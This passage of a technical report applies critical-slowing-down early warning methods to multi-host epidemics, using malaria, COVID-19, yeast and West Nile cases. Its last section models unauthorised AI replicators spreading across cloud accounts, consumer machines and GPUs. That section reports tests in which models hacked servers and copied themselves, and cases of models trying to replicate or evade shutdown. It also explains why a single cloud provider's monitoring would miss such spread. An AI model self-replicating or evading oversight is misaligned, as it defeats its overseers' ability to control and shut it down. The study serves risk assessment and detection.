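4. move the window forward and check whether that eigenvalue rises

The largest eigenvalue is the variance of the weighted mix of records that fluctuates most. Close to a threshold, that mix should be the slow mode, so nobody has to know in advance which host type to watch. Yu, MacLaren and Masuda (2025), in *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals*, cite several earlier studies that used this eigenvalue. They also give the equation that connects C to the Jacobian, which in the notation used here is:

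JC + CJᵀ + Q = 0

Q is the covariance matrix of the noise. C depends on both J and Q, so stronger noise can raise the largest eigenvalue of C even if nothing about the infection has changed.

Vector autoregression separates the two by estimating J. It predicts all the counts at one time from all the counts one interval, δ, earlier:

x(t + δ) = A·x(t) + noise

Here x lists the deviations of every record from its mean, and A is a table of coefficients. To find A, the analyst needs C and a table of lagged covariances, C_δ, which compares each record with every record one interval earlier. Then:

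A = C_δ·C⁻¹ = e^(Jδ)

If the largest eigenvalue of A is μ, the slowest recovery time is −δ/ln μ. With one host type, A is the autocorrelation, and the formula reduces to the single-population one. With several host types, the method needs evenly spaced counts from every host type that matters for transmission, over a period in which J hardly changes.

*Data-driven identification of reliable sensor species to predict regime shifts* uses a closely related method that engineers developed to study vibrating structures. Lagged covariances shrink with the interval in the same way as a disturbance fades with time, so fitting many intervals at once recovers several eigenvalues and eigenvectors of J, including the slow mode.

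A cheaper option is to choose a few places as sentinels, calculate the variance of each one's counts, and average the results. Masuda's group scores a possible set of sentinels with an index, d:

d = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(v₁ + v₂)

μ₁ and μ₂ are the expected values of the signal far from the threshold and close to it, and v₁ and v₂ are its sampling variances. A high d means that the signal changes by much more than its own error. To calculate it, researchers need to know how the system behaves close to the threshold, so a health agency would need a model or records of an earlier approach.

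All these methods need many counts from each place, but spatial signals need only one. Phillips and colleagues applied such signals to opinions about vaccines. For case counts, the simplest signal is the variance across places. Others include the coefficient of variation, the skewness, and Moran's I, which measures whether connected places have similar counts and so requires a map of the connections.

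### Two small systems

The two pairs of host types from earlier sections are useful for testing these methods. In the weakly connected pair, R rises from 0.51 to 0.95, but almost all the slowing is in type 1. In the spillover pair, animals infect people more and more often, but R stays at 0. The table gives the values each method would produce with unlimited data and equal, independent noise in the two types.

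| Measure | Weakly connected pair, R = 0.51 → 0.95 | Spillover pair, R = 0 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of type 2 alone | 0.72 → 0.77 | 0.5 → 6.8 |
| Largest eigenvalue of C | 1.0 → 10.8 | 0.5 → 7.0 |
| Average of the two variances | 0.86 → 5.8 | 0.5 → 3.6 |
| Variance across the two types at one moment | 0.79 → 5.0 | 0.5 → 2.4 |
| Slowest recovery time from J (weeks) | 2.0 → 21.7 | 1.0 → 1.0 |

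Every method that uses both records detects the real approach, which the type 2 counts alone would not show. But only the estimate of J avoids the false alarm, because the other methods measure the size of the fluctuations, whatever the cause.

Adding a measure of time does not necessarily fix this. Yu and colleagues describe degenerate fingerprinting, which uses the main eigenvectors of C to combine the records into one or a few series. For the spillover pair, the one-week autocorrelation of the leading series would rise from 0.37 to 0.71, almost exactly as it does in the human counts. Showing that infections in people depend on infections in animals, but not the reverse, requires the lagged covariances between the two.

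The correlation between the two records is even more misleading. It rises from 0.08 to 0.27 in the weakly connected pair and from 0 to 0.68 in the spillover pair, so the false alarm in the spillover pair is stronger than the real warning. This matters for dynamical network biomarkers, which *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (Proverbio, Katz and Giordano, 2025) includes among the indicators of lost resilience in complex networks. These methods look for a group of variables that fluctuate more, and more closely together, before a transition, but stronger links between hosts can produce the same pattern when no threshold is near.

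Unequal noise can also keep the largest eigenvalue of C from rising much during a real approach to the threshold. If disturbances in type 2 of the weakly connected pair are ten times as large as those in type 1, the eigenvalue rises by only about 1%, from 71.8 to 72.5, because it mostly measures the noise in type 2. A large city can dominate C in the same way because it has more cases. In the two-type example, dividing each record by its initial standard deviation would make the eigenvalue rise from 1.3 to 12.2. This adjustment does not change the recovery time calculated from J.

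### The cost of estimating J

J has an entry for the effect of each host type or place on itself and on every other, so n types or places need n² entries. Two need 4, ten need 100, and 100 need 10,000. Twenty years of weekly counts from 100 places would provide 104,000 numbers, or about ten for each entry. Two years would provide only 103 week-to-week changes in each place to estimate that place's 100 entries, which is far too few without further assumptions.

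One such assumption is that infection passes directly only between certain places. If each of 100 places had ten known neighbours, J would have 1,100 unknown entries instead of 10,000, but the estimate would depend on the map of neighbours being right. C has 5,050 distinct entries for the same 100 places, and averaging the variances from 20 sentinels requires only those 20 estimates.

Even a small J can be hard to estimate. In the spillover pair, animals strongly affect people, so a slight error in the estimated effect of people on animals can make it look as if infection loops between them. With 100 weekly counts, that estimate has a standard error of about 0.035. If it were one standard error too high and everything else were exactly right, the recovery time would appear to be about two weeks instead of one. That is still much shorter than the 22 weeks of the weakly connected pair near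 its threshold, so the method could probably distinguish the two pairs.

Reporting errors cause a larger problem. They add to the variance of a record but not to its covariance with earlier counts, so they make recovery look faster than it is. If they added half as much again to each variance in the weakly connected pair, the estimated recovery time near the threshold would be about 2 weeks instead of 22. If the errors in different weeks are unrelated, an analyst can avoid this bias by using two lagged tables and leaving out C:

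A = C_2δ·C_δ⁻¹

C_2δ compares counts two intervals apart. The bias disappears, but the estimate becomes less precise because the covariances are smaller at longer intervals.

There is no similar remedy for a missing host type. If nobody counts the animals, J shrinks to a single number based on the human counts, and the false alarm returns.

### Tests of averaged variances

Yu and colleagues tested whether adding covariances between places gives a better signal than variances alone. They began with networks of four nodes, where a node is any unit with its own record, such as a town or a species. In a chain where the two outer nodes received much weaker noise than the inner ones, the best signal was the average of the outer nodes' variances, with d = 7.8. Adding the covariance between them reduced d to 6.8. When all four nodes received equal noise, the best signal was the average of all four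 variances.

They then simulated 23 larger networks, with between 34 and 379 nodes, using four models:

- the susceptible-infectious-susceptible (SIS) model, in which hosts can catch an infection again as soon as they recover
- species that benefit from each other
- genes that regulate each other
- an abstract system in which each node has two stable states

In one study's simulations, conditions changed in small steps until the first node tipped into a different state, and each node was measured 100 times at every step. Among signals calculated from five randomly chosen nodes, the average of the five variances did best in all four models. In the SIS model, Kendall's τ was lower than for the average variance by 0.12 on average when the signal was the average of all 25 entries in the nodes' covariance matrix, and by more than 0.5 when the signal used mostly covariances between different nodes.

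The average of all 25 entries is the variance of the five nodes' average count, which is proportional to the variance of their total. The comparison therefore suggests that an agency with separate district records should calculate a variance for each district and then average the variances, instead of adding up the cases first. Fluctuations in different places are partly independent, so averaging partly cancels the errors in their variances. With 100 independent measurements, the variance of the total has a relative error of about 14%, however many places it covers. The average of five variances would have an error of about 6% if the places were similar and fluctuated independently.

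The largest eigenvalue of C also did worse than averaged variances in the five cases Yu and colleagues checked, including an SIS model on a network of dolphins. But in the weakly connected pair, it does about as well as the average of the two variances, with d about 6.3 for both. The type 1 variance alone also gives about 6.3, while the type 2 variance gives 0.3. Yu and colleagues also note that they compared random sets of nodes, and covariances from a carefully chosen set might do better.

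These values of d are too high for disease records because the formula assumes that measurements are independent, and weekly counts near a threshold are not. When the recovery time is 22 weeks, 100 weekly counts contain about as much information on the variance as five independent ones. For type 1, this lowers d from 6.3 to about 1.4.

### Tests of spatial signals

Spatial signals don't require waiting for many independent counts, but until recently researchers had tested them mostly on regular grids, where every place has the same number of neighbours. In *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics*, MacLaren, Aihara and Masuda (2025) tested six spatial signals on 35 irregular networks with the same four types of model. They raised or lowered either the strength of the connections or an outside stress, which gave ten realistic combinations. Only two of these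 were epidemics, one an SIS model with rising infection and the other an SIS model with falling infection.

A signal counted as successful if it rose faster as the tipping point approached than it had at the start, or if it first fell and then rose clearly.

| Spatial signal | Share of simulations in which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | 76.3% |
| Skewness | 69.4% |
| Variance | 54.3% |
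| Standard deviation | 53.7% |
| Moran's I | 48.0% |
| Kurtosis | 42.3% |

No signal performed best in every setting, and results from a regular grid were a poor guide to results from the irregular networks. Skewness succeeded in only two of the ten combinations on a grid, probably because all the nodes there have equivalent positions and none diverges from the rest.

The results are mixed partly because places differ even when no threshold is near. A well-connected city may always have more cases than a village, and the raw spatial variance includes that difference. Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, tried to remove such differences by subtracting each place's early average before calculating the variance.

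Suppose three towns normally have 10, 20 and 60 cases a week, and later have 9, 25 and 45. The variance across the raw counts falls from 700 to 325. Subtracting each town's normal count first makes the variance rise instead, from 0 to 105, because the towns changed by different amounts (−1, +5 and −15).

Bandara and colleagues tested this on 40 networks, the largest with 6,927 nodes, in the same ten combinations. They calculated the baseline from the first five steps of each simulation, then tested statistically whether the signal began to rise more steeply before the first node tipped. The adjusted variance passed in at least 85% of networks in eight combinations, and in at least 60% in the other two. The raw variance passed in no more than 20% of networks in any model when the connections weakened. The adjusted coefficient of variation also improved, but adjusting skewness, kurtosis or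 Moran's I did not make them reliable.

The SIS model with rising infection, the case most relevant to an emerging disease, was among the hardest for the adjusted signals.

The adjusted variance from one snapshot also did better than the variance of a single randomly chosen node over time, even with 200 nearly independent measurements of that node at each step. This is strong evidence for watching many places, but a fairer comparison for a health agency would apply both methods to the records from all its districts.

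#### What the network tests leave out

In all three studies, the researchers scored only simulations that were approaching a tipping point, so these tests measure how often a signal rises before a transition but not how often it rises without one. The adjusted variance rises whenever places move away from their baselines by different amounts, so it could rise because one town improved its reporting.

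All three studies also excluded the spillover problem by using undirected links, which means that if node A can infect node B, B can infect A equally easily. Bandara and colleagues list directed and weighted networks as future work. Until someone tests them, the results give little evidence about infections that pass mostly one way, such as those that people catch from animals.

It is also unclear how much of the spatial signal comes from critical slowing down. MacLaren and colleagues explain several successes by the behaviour of well-connected nodes, which receive more from their neighbours, so their levels diverge from those of other nodes as the tipping point approaches. This is a change in average levels, which an agency might notice by seeing cases rise faster in some towns than in others. Such a signal can still be useful, but it would not show that recovery had slowed.

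Bandara and colleagues' method also requires a baseline from a time when the system was far from its threshold. Researchers know when that was in a simulation, but a health agency that started counting when R was already 0.8 would not.

### How many places, and which ones

Bandara and colleagues found that using about 20% of the nodes gave almost the same performance as using all of them. They tried eight ways of choosing the nodes, such as picking those with the highest or lowest baselines, or those whose measurements varied most or least at the start. These rules did about as well as random choice.

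This seems to conflict with *Data-driven identification of reliable sensor species*, in which the choice of species or patches mattered. In a chain of four competing species, the second and third accounted for most of the slow mode and gave clear warnings, while the first and fourth were unreliable. The study also simulated a harvested population spread over 25 patches in 400 runs, half of which approached a collapse. Five patches chosen for their share of the estimated slow mode gave a higher AUC than any of 200 randomly chosen sets of five.

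Both studies used data from about a fifth of the places, so the fraction does not explain the difference, but the number of places may. A fifth of 25 patches is five, and a random five can easily miss the corner where recovery is slowest. In the networks Bandara and colleagues used, a fifth ranged from about six nodes to nearly 1,400. If the nodes were independent and their values followed a bell curve, a variance estimated from six nodes would have a relative error of about 63%. The error would be 32% with 20 nodes and 4% with 1,400.

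The selection rules were different too. Bandara and colleagues ranked nodes by their early levels and variability, which may have little to do with the slow mode. Those simple rules did not help, but a better rule might exist. They also averaged the results over 40 networks and ten combinations, which could hide cases in which the choice of nodes mattered.

*Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (Masuda, Eldo and Bandara, 2026) provides further evidence that the choice of sentinels matters when there are few of them. The researchers used a few nodes, such as 4 of the 62 in the dolphin network, to estimate the state of all the others. Choosing the nodes carefully was consistently important across 17 models and 14 networks. Random choice sometimes failed badly, especially when the researchers had fitted their method to models of epidemics in places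 linked by travel and then applied it to a different kind of system. However, they tested how well the sentinels reveal the network's current state, and a set that does this well may not give the best early warning.

The evidence on choosing nodes for early warning comes mostly from ecology and other fields. The chain of species and the harvested patches are ecological models, and both collapse abruptly. Only two of the ten combinations behind the 20% result use SIS epidemics, and those two track each node's probability of infection, with a little added noise, instead of reported cases.

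Whether a sample of places reveals a disease's slow mode depends on how widely that mode is spread. If transmission is rising across a whole country, a random fifth of its districts will probably show it. But if only one town out of 100 is approaching its threshold, a random sample of 20 towns will leave that town out four times out of five, and then no way of combining the records will reveal the slowing.

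An agency could count cases everywhere for a while, estimate the slow mode, rank places by how informative they are, and then keep counting only in the top-ranked ones. *Data-driven identification of reliable sensor species* suggests that such a ranking should stay valid for a reasonable period if conditions change smoothly, but it also notes that a mode that was not the slowest earlier can eventually become unstable.

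The weakly connected pair shows how this could happen. At the start, type 1 has most of the slow mode, so an agency might stop counting type 2. Suppose transmission then rises within type 2 until each type 2 infection causes 0.95 others in type 2. R reaches 0.96 and the variance of type 2 rises about 15-fold, but the agency now counts only type 1, whose variance rises by just 10%.

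## Evidence from laboratory populations and disease records

Researchers can keep a laboratory system at several distances from a threshold and disturb many copies of it, which no health agency can do with a disease. Chen, Sanchez and colleagues (2013) did this with two interacting strains of yeast in *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse*, and estimated the pair's dominant eigenvalue. They studied the collapse of a small ecosystem, not the emergence of an epidemic, but their experiment tested whether slowing down can be measured in a real coupled system.

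### Two yeast strains near collapse

Both strains grew on sucrose, which yeast must break down into simpler sugars. The "producers" make the enzyme for this, but about 99% of the resulting sugar drifts away from the cell that made it. The "parasites" lack the enzyme and live on that sugar. (The journal version, *Dynamics of a producer-freeloader ecosystem on the brink of collapse*, calls them freeloaders.)

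Each day, the team let the yeast grow for 23.5 hours and then moved a small fraction of it into fresh medium. At a dilution factor of 1,000, one cell in a thousand stays in the experiment, so dilution acts like a death rate. The yeast population collapsed at a dilution factor of around 2,000.

The main experiment used 240 populations, 30 at each of eight dilution factors from 50 to 1,600. They started with different mixes of the two strains and moved towards a stable mix over the seven days that the team followed them. The team then fitted the same kind of vector autoregression as in the previous section, with one day between counts. The table of coefficients, A, describes change over a whole day, so its dominant eigenvalue has a size of 1 at the threshold, where the eigenvalue of J would be 0.

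The eigenvalue grew substantially as the dilution factor rose, reaching 0.88 (standard error 0.04) at 1,600, which corresponds to a recovery time of about eight days. In a separate 14-day experiment at a dilution factor of 1,333, it was 0.83 ± 0.11, or about five days. The difference between these two values is well within their errors, so the evidence for slowing down comes from the trend across the whole range. The value at 1,600 also depends on the analysis, falling to 0.80 when the team required the fit to oscillate, as the populations did at most dilution factors.

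Counts of a single strain were much harder to interpret, and anyone counting only producers might have thought the ecosystem was thriving. The number of producers grew as conditions worsened and was highest close to the collapse, because they faced less competition from parasites.

The coefficient of variation between replicate populations rose sharply in both strains. But neither the autocorrelation nor the recovery time of a single strain rose significantly, although both had risen in an earlier experiment with producers alone. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the oscillations. At a dilution factor of 1,333, the two strains moved through about 39° of a cycle per day, so a full cycle took about nine days. By their formula, the one-day autocorrelation of either strain would then approach only 0.78 at the threshold, instead of 1. A recovery time fitted to the first few days mostly reflects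 the speed of the cycle, not how quickly the cycles shrink.

They therefore warn that a single species may not give reliable signals, especially when interactions cause oscillations. They add that even without oscillations, a species may contribute too little to the slow mode, as type 2 did in the weakly connected pair.

Only the second problem should carry over to infected hosts below the epidemic threshold. K has no negative entries, so the slow mode there fades without oscillating. The experiment also had advantages over disease surveillance, because the team could compare many copies of the same ecosystem and conditions stayed constant while they measured each one. It showed that recovery was slower closer to collapse, but not that anyone could have detected the change in a single deteriorating population.

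### Malaria in Kericho

Disease records usually cover one population approaching the threshold once. In *Early warning signals of malaria resurgence in Kericho, Kenya*, Harris, Hay and Drake (2020) analysed monthly malaria cases from a company hospital that served two fairly isolated tea plantations. The drug chloroquine had largely kept malaria under control there. In April 1993, cases reached two and a half times the previous monthly record. Earlier research attributed this outbreak to chloroquine resistance.

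Chloroquine was still fully effective in December 1981, so the team treated the period from then until April 1993 as the approach to R = 1. They calculated ten indicators in a 40-month moving window and measured each trend with Kendall's τ. To judge whether a trend could be due to chance, they shuffled the monthly counts 10,000 times and repeated the calculation. The p-value is the share of shuffled records with a more extreme τ than the original.

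| Indicator | τ, December 1981 to April 1993 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.157 |
| Autocovariance | 0.89 | 0.008 |
| Variance | 0.79 | 0.039 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.74 | 0.064 |
| Recovery time, calculated from autocorrelation | 0.74 | 0.033 |
| Index of dispersion | 0.71 | 0.063 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.54 | 0.168 |
| Month-to-month change in variance | 0.46 | 0.153 |
| Skewness | 0.15 | 0.415 |
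| Kurtosis | −0.02 | 0.505 |

Nine of the ten indicators rose, as the theory predicts, but only three had p-values below 0.05 over the whole period. Harris and colleagues also repeated the test every month for the last 96 months, as a health agency might. In these monthly tests, the p-values for variance, its month-to-month change, autocovariance, autocorrelation and recovery time all fell below 0.05 at some point. The p-value for the change in variance was the first to fall below 0.05, about 65 months before the outbreak, but it rose again within months. Autocovariance passed the threshold 15 months before the outbreak, and variance only four months before.

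These five results are not independent, because some of the indicators are calculated from others. Testing ten indicators every month for eight years also makes it more likely that some p-values will be low by chance. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a correction for testing several related statistics.

The shuffling probably also makes the p-values too low. It removes the correlation between successive months, but malaria counts would be correlated even if R were constant, because infections last for some time and transmission is seasonal. A fairer comparison would use records that have this correlation but are not approaching a threshold.

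#### What human cases can show

In principle, slower recovery in human malaria cases can be evidence about the whole transmission cycle. In the earlier human-mosquito example, the slow mode accounts for more than 99% of the variance in human infections if the noise is equally strong in both hosts.

The cause of the slowing is harder to identify. Chloroquine resistance raises R because people stay infected for longer and infect more mosquitoes. But longer infections also slow recovery even if R stays the same, as in that example. Some patients whose treatment failed may also have returned to the hospital and been counted again, which would raise the autocorrelation without any new transmission.

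Variance and autocovariance, the other two indicators with low p-values over the whole period, would also rise if more infections arrived from outside. That explanation is less likely at Kericho because few people moved there. A steady change in reporting is also less likely because the number of people entitled to use the hospital stayed constant.

Mosquito records would help separate these explanations by letting researchers estimate J and its dominant eigenvalue. With human cases alone, the signals are consistent with an approaching threshold but do not show where it was. The team had no separate estimate of R and used the date of the outbreak as the date of the threshold. Outbreaks usually lag behind R = 1 because cases take time to build up, so R may have crossed the threshold months earlier. In that case, the four-month warning from variance may have come after the threshold.

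The study also had no similar plantation where chloroquine kept working for comparison, so it cannot show how often the indicators would have raised a false alarm. Kericho is a promising example of the theory, but one outbreak is weak evidence that the indicators could predict future outbreaks.

### The second COVID-19 wave

COVID-19 approached the epidemic threshold, R = 1, in many places within a few months. Dablander and colleagues used daily case reports from 27 European countries to test whether ten indicators rose before the second wave in 2020. They estimated R in each country and examined the period from R's lowest point after the first wave to its highest point after it rose above 1 again. They then compared each indicator's trend with its trends in 500 simulated records that had short-term fluctuations similar to those in the country's data but no long-term change.

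Across the 270 combinations of country and indicator, 61 showed a significant fall and only 22 a significant rise. Fifteen of the 27 countries are instructive enough to list by result:

| Result | Countries |
|---|---|
| Two or three indicators rose | Latvia, United Kingdom, Slovenia, Estonia |
| One rose and none fell | Romania |
| Three or four fell | Luxembourg, Netherlands, Hungary, Ireland, Austria, Czechia, Sweden |
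| Five or six fell | Germany, Belgium, Slovakia |

No country had more than three rising indicators, even though the test included data from after R had passed 1, when the mean and variance should still have been rising.

Dablander and colleagues attribute the result to overlapping time scales. The theory assumes that cases have settled at a low level before R slowly rises. In Europe, R began to rise while cases from the first wave were still falling, and typically went from its lowest point to its highest in about six weeks. With the 5.2-day latent period and 10-day infectious period they assumed in their simulations, the recovery time is about 26 days at R = 0.5 and 150 days at R = 0.9. Even if R had stayed at 0.5 for those six weeks, infections would have fallen only about fivefold, so the indicators mostly measured the decline of the first wave.

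Their simulations support the explanation. When R stayed at 0.5 for 200 days before rising, most indicators worked well. When it stayed there for only 25 or 50 days and then rose quickly, autocorrelation tended to fall before the second wave.

The mean still had an excellent AUC in the fastest simulations, because cases fell less steeply before a second wave than when none followed. But a health agency sees only one of these outcomes, so it cannot compare them. The statistical test used on the real data almost never gave a warning in these simulations, because it tested for a rise and the indicators were falling. Treating a fall as the warning would not help, since the indicators also fell when no second wave followed.

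Dablander and colleagues cite a more favourable study of COVID-19, O'Brien and Clements's 2021 paper *Early warning signals predict emergence of COVID-19 waves*. The results from Dablander's team do not rule out useful signals when R rises slowly from a settled state, as it may have done at Kericho, but the team suggests that estimating R directly might be just as easy and more reliable.

The study also provides little evidence about coupling between places. Travellers carried infections between these countries, but the team analysed each country's total separately.

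### Results across many diseases

Published studies give a much more positive impression than the COVID-19 results. Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks*, reviewed 37 studies, 16 of which used real-world data. All but one of the 37 found significant signs of critical slowing down before an outbreak began or ended. This doesn't mean that the signals work 36 times out of 37, because a study can report a significant sign when only some of its indicators rise, and researchers may be less likely to publish failures.

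The 2025 preprint *Early warning signals of emerging infectious diseases* tests 19 indicators on 184 time series, which contain 390 outbreaks of 31 diseases in 134 regions. It reports that the indicators reliably warned of outbreaks, and that combining the most accurate ones gave an average lead time of 18 to 21 days. Lead times were longer for diseases with longer incubation periods and in regions with a higher human development index, which combines measures such as income and life expectancy.

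This range makes it less likely that the signals work only for one disease or place. But the abstract gives no AUC or false-alarm rate, and lead time alone does not show how many warnings would be false.

The preprint measures lead time to the start of an outbreak, which may not be when R reaches 1. If infections last a week and R is 1.2, cases take about three and a half weeks to double. A warning three weeks before an outbreak could therefore come after R has passed 1, when cases are already growing. It might still give hospitals time to prepare, but it would not be evidence of critical slowing down before R reaches 1.

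At least 206 of the 390 outbreaks must have followed an earlier one in the same series, because there were only 184 series. Some may have followed closely enough to cause the problem that Dablander and colleagues found, so separate results for first and later outbreaks would be useful.

### Following several hosts together

None of these studies followed several host types together up to an epidemic threshold. The Kericho and COVID-19 studies counted only people, and the yeast experiment followed two populations but did not involve an infection.

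The closest test is a simulation of West Nile virus in mosquitoes, people, horses and two bird species, described in *Multivariate resilience indicators to anticipate vector-borne disease outbreaks* (Delecroix, ten Bosch and colleagues, 2025). The virus circulates between mosquitoes and birds, and also infects people and horses, which are dead-end hosts. In the simulation, one bird species often died of the infection, while the other showed no symptoms and was the mosquitoes' preferred host.

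Researchers ran 100 simulations in which mosquitoes bit increasingly often, raising R from 0.7 to 1 over 428 weeks, and compared them with 100 in which R stayed at 0.8. They also added a few infected birds or mosquitoes at different fixed values of R and confirmed that recovery slowed near the epidemic threshold, R = 1.

The variance of human infections was the best signal from a single record, with an AUC of 0.88, even though people did not contribute to transmission. The best combined signal, the average variance of records from mosquitoes and the symptomless birds, had an AUC of 0.94. On average, though, combining records raised the AUC only from 0.79 to 0.81, and it required up to four times as much data. Combining records helped more when observations were less frequent or missed more infections.

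Signals from hosts that were more involved in transmission did not give better warnings in the West Nile model, whereas the choice of host type mattered a great deal in the weakly connected pair. This is probably because all the hosts in the West Nile model caught the virus from the same mosquitoes, so the slow mode affected all of them. In the model, people and horses were also infected fairly often, and the team warns that signals from these hosts could be worse where such infections are rare.

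Researchers have called for tests on real data, but the data would be difficult to assemble. People, livestock and wildlife are often monitored by different authorities. Mosquito surveillance usually records whether a batch of mosquitoes contains a virus, not how many are infected, and antibody tests in birds mainly reveal past infections. A convincing field test would need matching records from several hosts for years before the reproduction number R reached 1, and similar records from places where it never did.

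## AI replicators spread across cloud accounts, consumer machines and rented GPUs

The theory could also apply to AI software that copies itself from machine to machine, because the hosts need not be living things.

An AI replicator is a system that sets up working copies of itself without authorisation. A working copy needs the model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) and the software that runs the model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication similarly, but its definition depends on whether a human supervises the copying rather than whether anyone authorised it.

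The hosts could be cloud accounts, consumer machines such as home computers and TV boxes, or rented GPUs, the processors that run most large AI models. According to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, researchers at Anthropic have suggested three forms replication might take: a slow network on poorly secured devices, a model that breaks into data centres, and a model that scams people for computing credits. These roughly match the three host types.

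### Results of replication tests

An AI system may be able to replicate without ever trying to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability "capability" and the tendency to try "propensity". Most tests measure capability.

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, described the danger as "rogue replication", in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. According to *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an automated summary by PulseAugur, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of such agents. But METR gave low priority to a separate test threshold for replication, preferring to measure general abilities such as adaptation.

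The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has separately tested the skills that replication requires. *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divides replication into tasks such as obtaining computing resources and getting a model to run on them. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. According to AISI, a model that fails some of these tasks probably cannot replicate, but passing all of them would not prove that it can complete the whole sequence.

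UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives success rates of 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025 on its replication tests, which were simplified versions of the real task.

Air and colleagues, from the research group Palisade, tested the whole sequence. They instructed models to break into a test server and set up a working copy of an AI model there. The results changed sharply between releases:

| Model | Released | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
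|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |

The models in the table have no access to their own weights, so they installed a different model, Qwen3.5-122B, whose weights are public. Qwen3.5-122B copied itself in 19% of the runs in which it did not refuse, and a smaller Qwen model did so in 33%. The copies could also make further copies. In one run, a chain that began in Canada produced successive copies in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes.

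The targets were easy because each had one deliberate weakness and no layers of defence. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, Palisade also told the agents which machines to attack. In a simulator Palisade built from its success rates, Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. Because the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, this result is an upper limit on growth and gives little indication of whether R would exceed 1 against real defences.

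Anthropic published its own tests in October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete the individual steps but struggled with the full sequence. GLM-5.2, a more capable model, completed the sequence after Anthropic removed some of the security steps. Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight test machines in four of five runs and seven in the other. Again, the model that spread was a smaller one, not GLM-5.2 itself.

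Anthropic estimated that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Even if this extrapolation holds, it would not show how well the models would do against machines whose owners defend them.

### Evidence of spread outside tests

There are no confirmed cases of an AI replicator spreading in the real world. Sourbut (2026) writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents have already broken into outside systems and out of their own test environments, but that full escape is still hypothetical. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, the company said Claude had not copied itself out in any of them.

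There is some evidence on whether models will try to replicate, but the results depend heavily on the situation. UK AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, but Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and others in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they controlled a group of machines and were under pressure to keep a service running.

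Outside experts disagree about how much the tests show. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". He also expects large copies to be easy to notice, because each might require sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it reasonable to consider the scenario but said nobody yet knows how likely it is.

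The lack of known cases does not show that R is below 1. If nobody has launched a replicator and none has escaped, there are no chains of copies to observe, whatever the value of R.

### An invented example with three host types

Nobody has measured outside a test how fast replicators would copy themselves or how fast people would remove them, so all the numbers in this example are invented. They illustrate how the theory would apply and do not estimate real risk.

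The example has this next-generation matrix, K:

| | Made by one cloud copy | Made by one consumer copy | Made by one GPU copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New copies on cloud accounts | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| New copies on consumer machines | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| New copies on rented GPUs | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |

A GPU copy produces 1.2 new copies in total, a cloud copy 0.8 and a consumer copy 0.7. The largest eigenvalue of K is 0.90, so R is 0.90 and the replicator cannot sustain itself.

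Let the removal rates be 1 per week for cloud accounts, 0.1 for consumer machines and 0.5 for GPUs. A provider might close a misused account within days, while the owner of a TV box might never notice the problem. The Jacobian, J, then gives the recovery times and the slow mode:

| | Cloud accounts | Consumer machines | Rented GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average life of a copy (weeks) | 1 | 10 | 2 |
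| Recovery time without the other types (weeks) | 1.3 | 16.7 | 2.9 |
| Share of copies in the slow mode | 8% | 80% | 12% |

With all three types coupled, the slow recovery time is about 36 weeks, more than twice that of any type alone. Cloud accounts receive about 40% of the new copies in the slow mode but hold only 8% of the copies at any moment, because copies there don't last long.

The table shows what a cloud provider would notice if people outside the system launched one copy per week into each host type, and if copying and removal happened at random. It compares this system with one in which every entry of K is half as large, so that R is 0.45. The last row is for one of four equally large cloud providers, where each new copy lands on one of the four at random.

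| | R = 0.45 | R = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow recovery time (weeks) | 13 | 36 |
| Autocorrelation ten weeks apart, consumer machines | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Autocorrelation ten weeks apart, all cloud accounts | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Autocorrelation ten weeks apart, one cloud provider | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The total count across cloud accounts gives some warning. The slow mode supplies about 40% of the variance in that count, much more than would be expected from its 8% share of copies, because disturbances confined to cloud accounts fade quickly. The signal is much weaker in a single provider's count. With 100 weekly counts, the standard error of the autocorrelation would be about 0.1, so the provider might well miss the rise from 0.00 to 0.18.

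The provider would also think the threshold was much further away than it is. If it treated its accounts as a single population and estimated R from the autocorrelation at a lag of one week, it would conclude that R had risen from 0.06 to 0.41.

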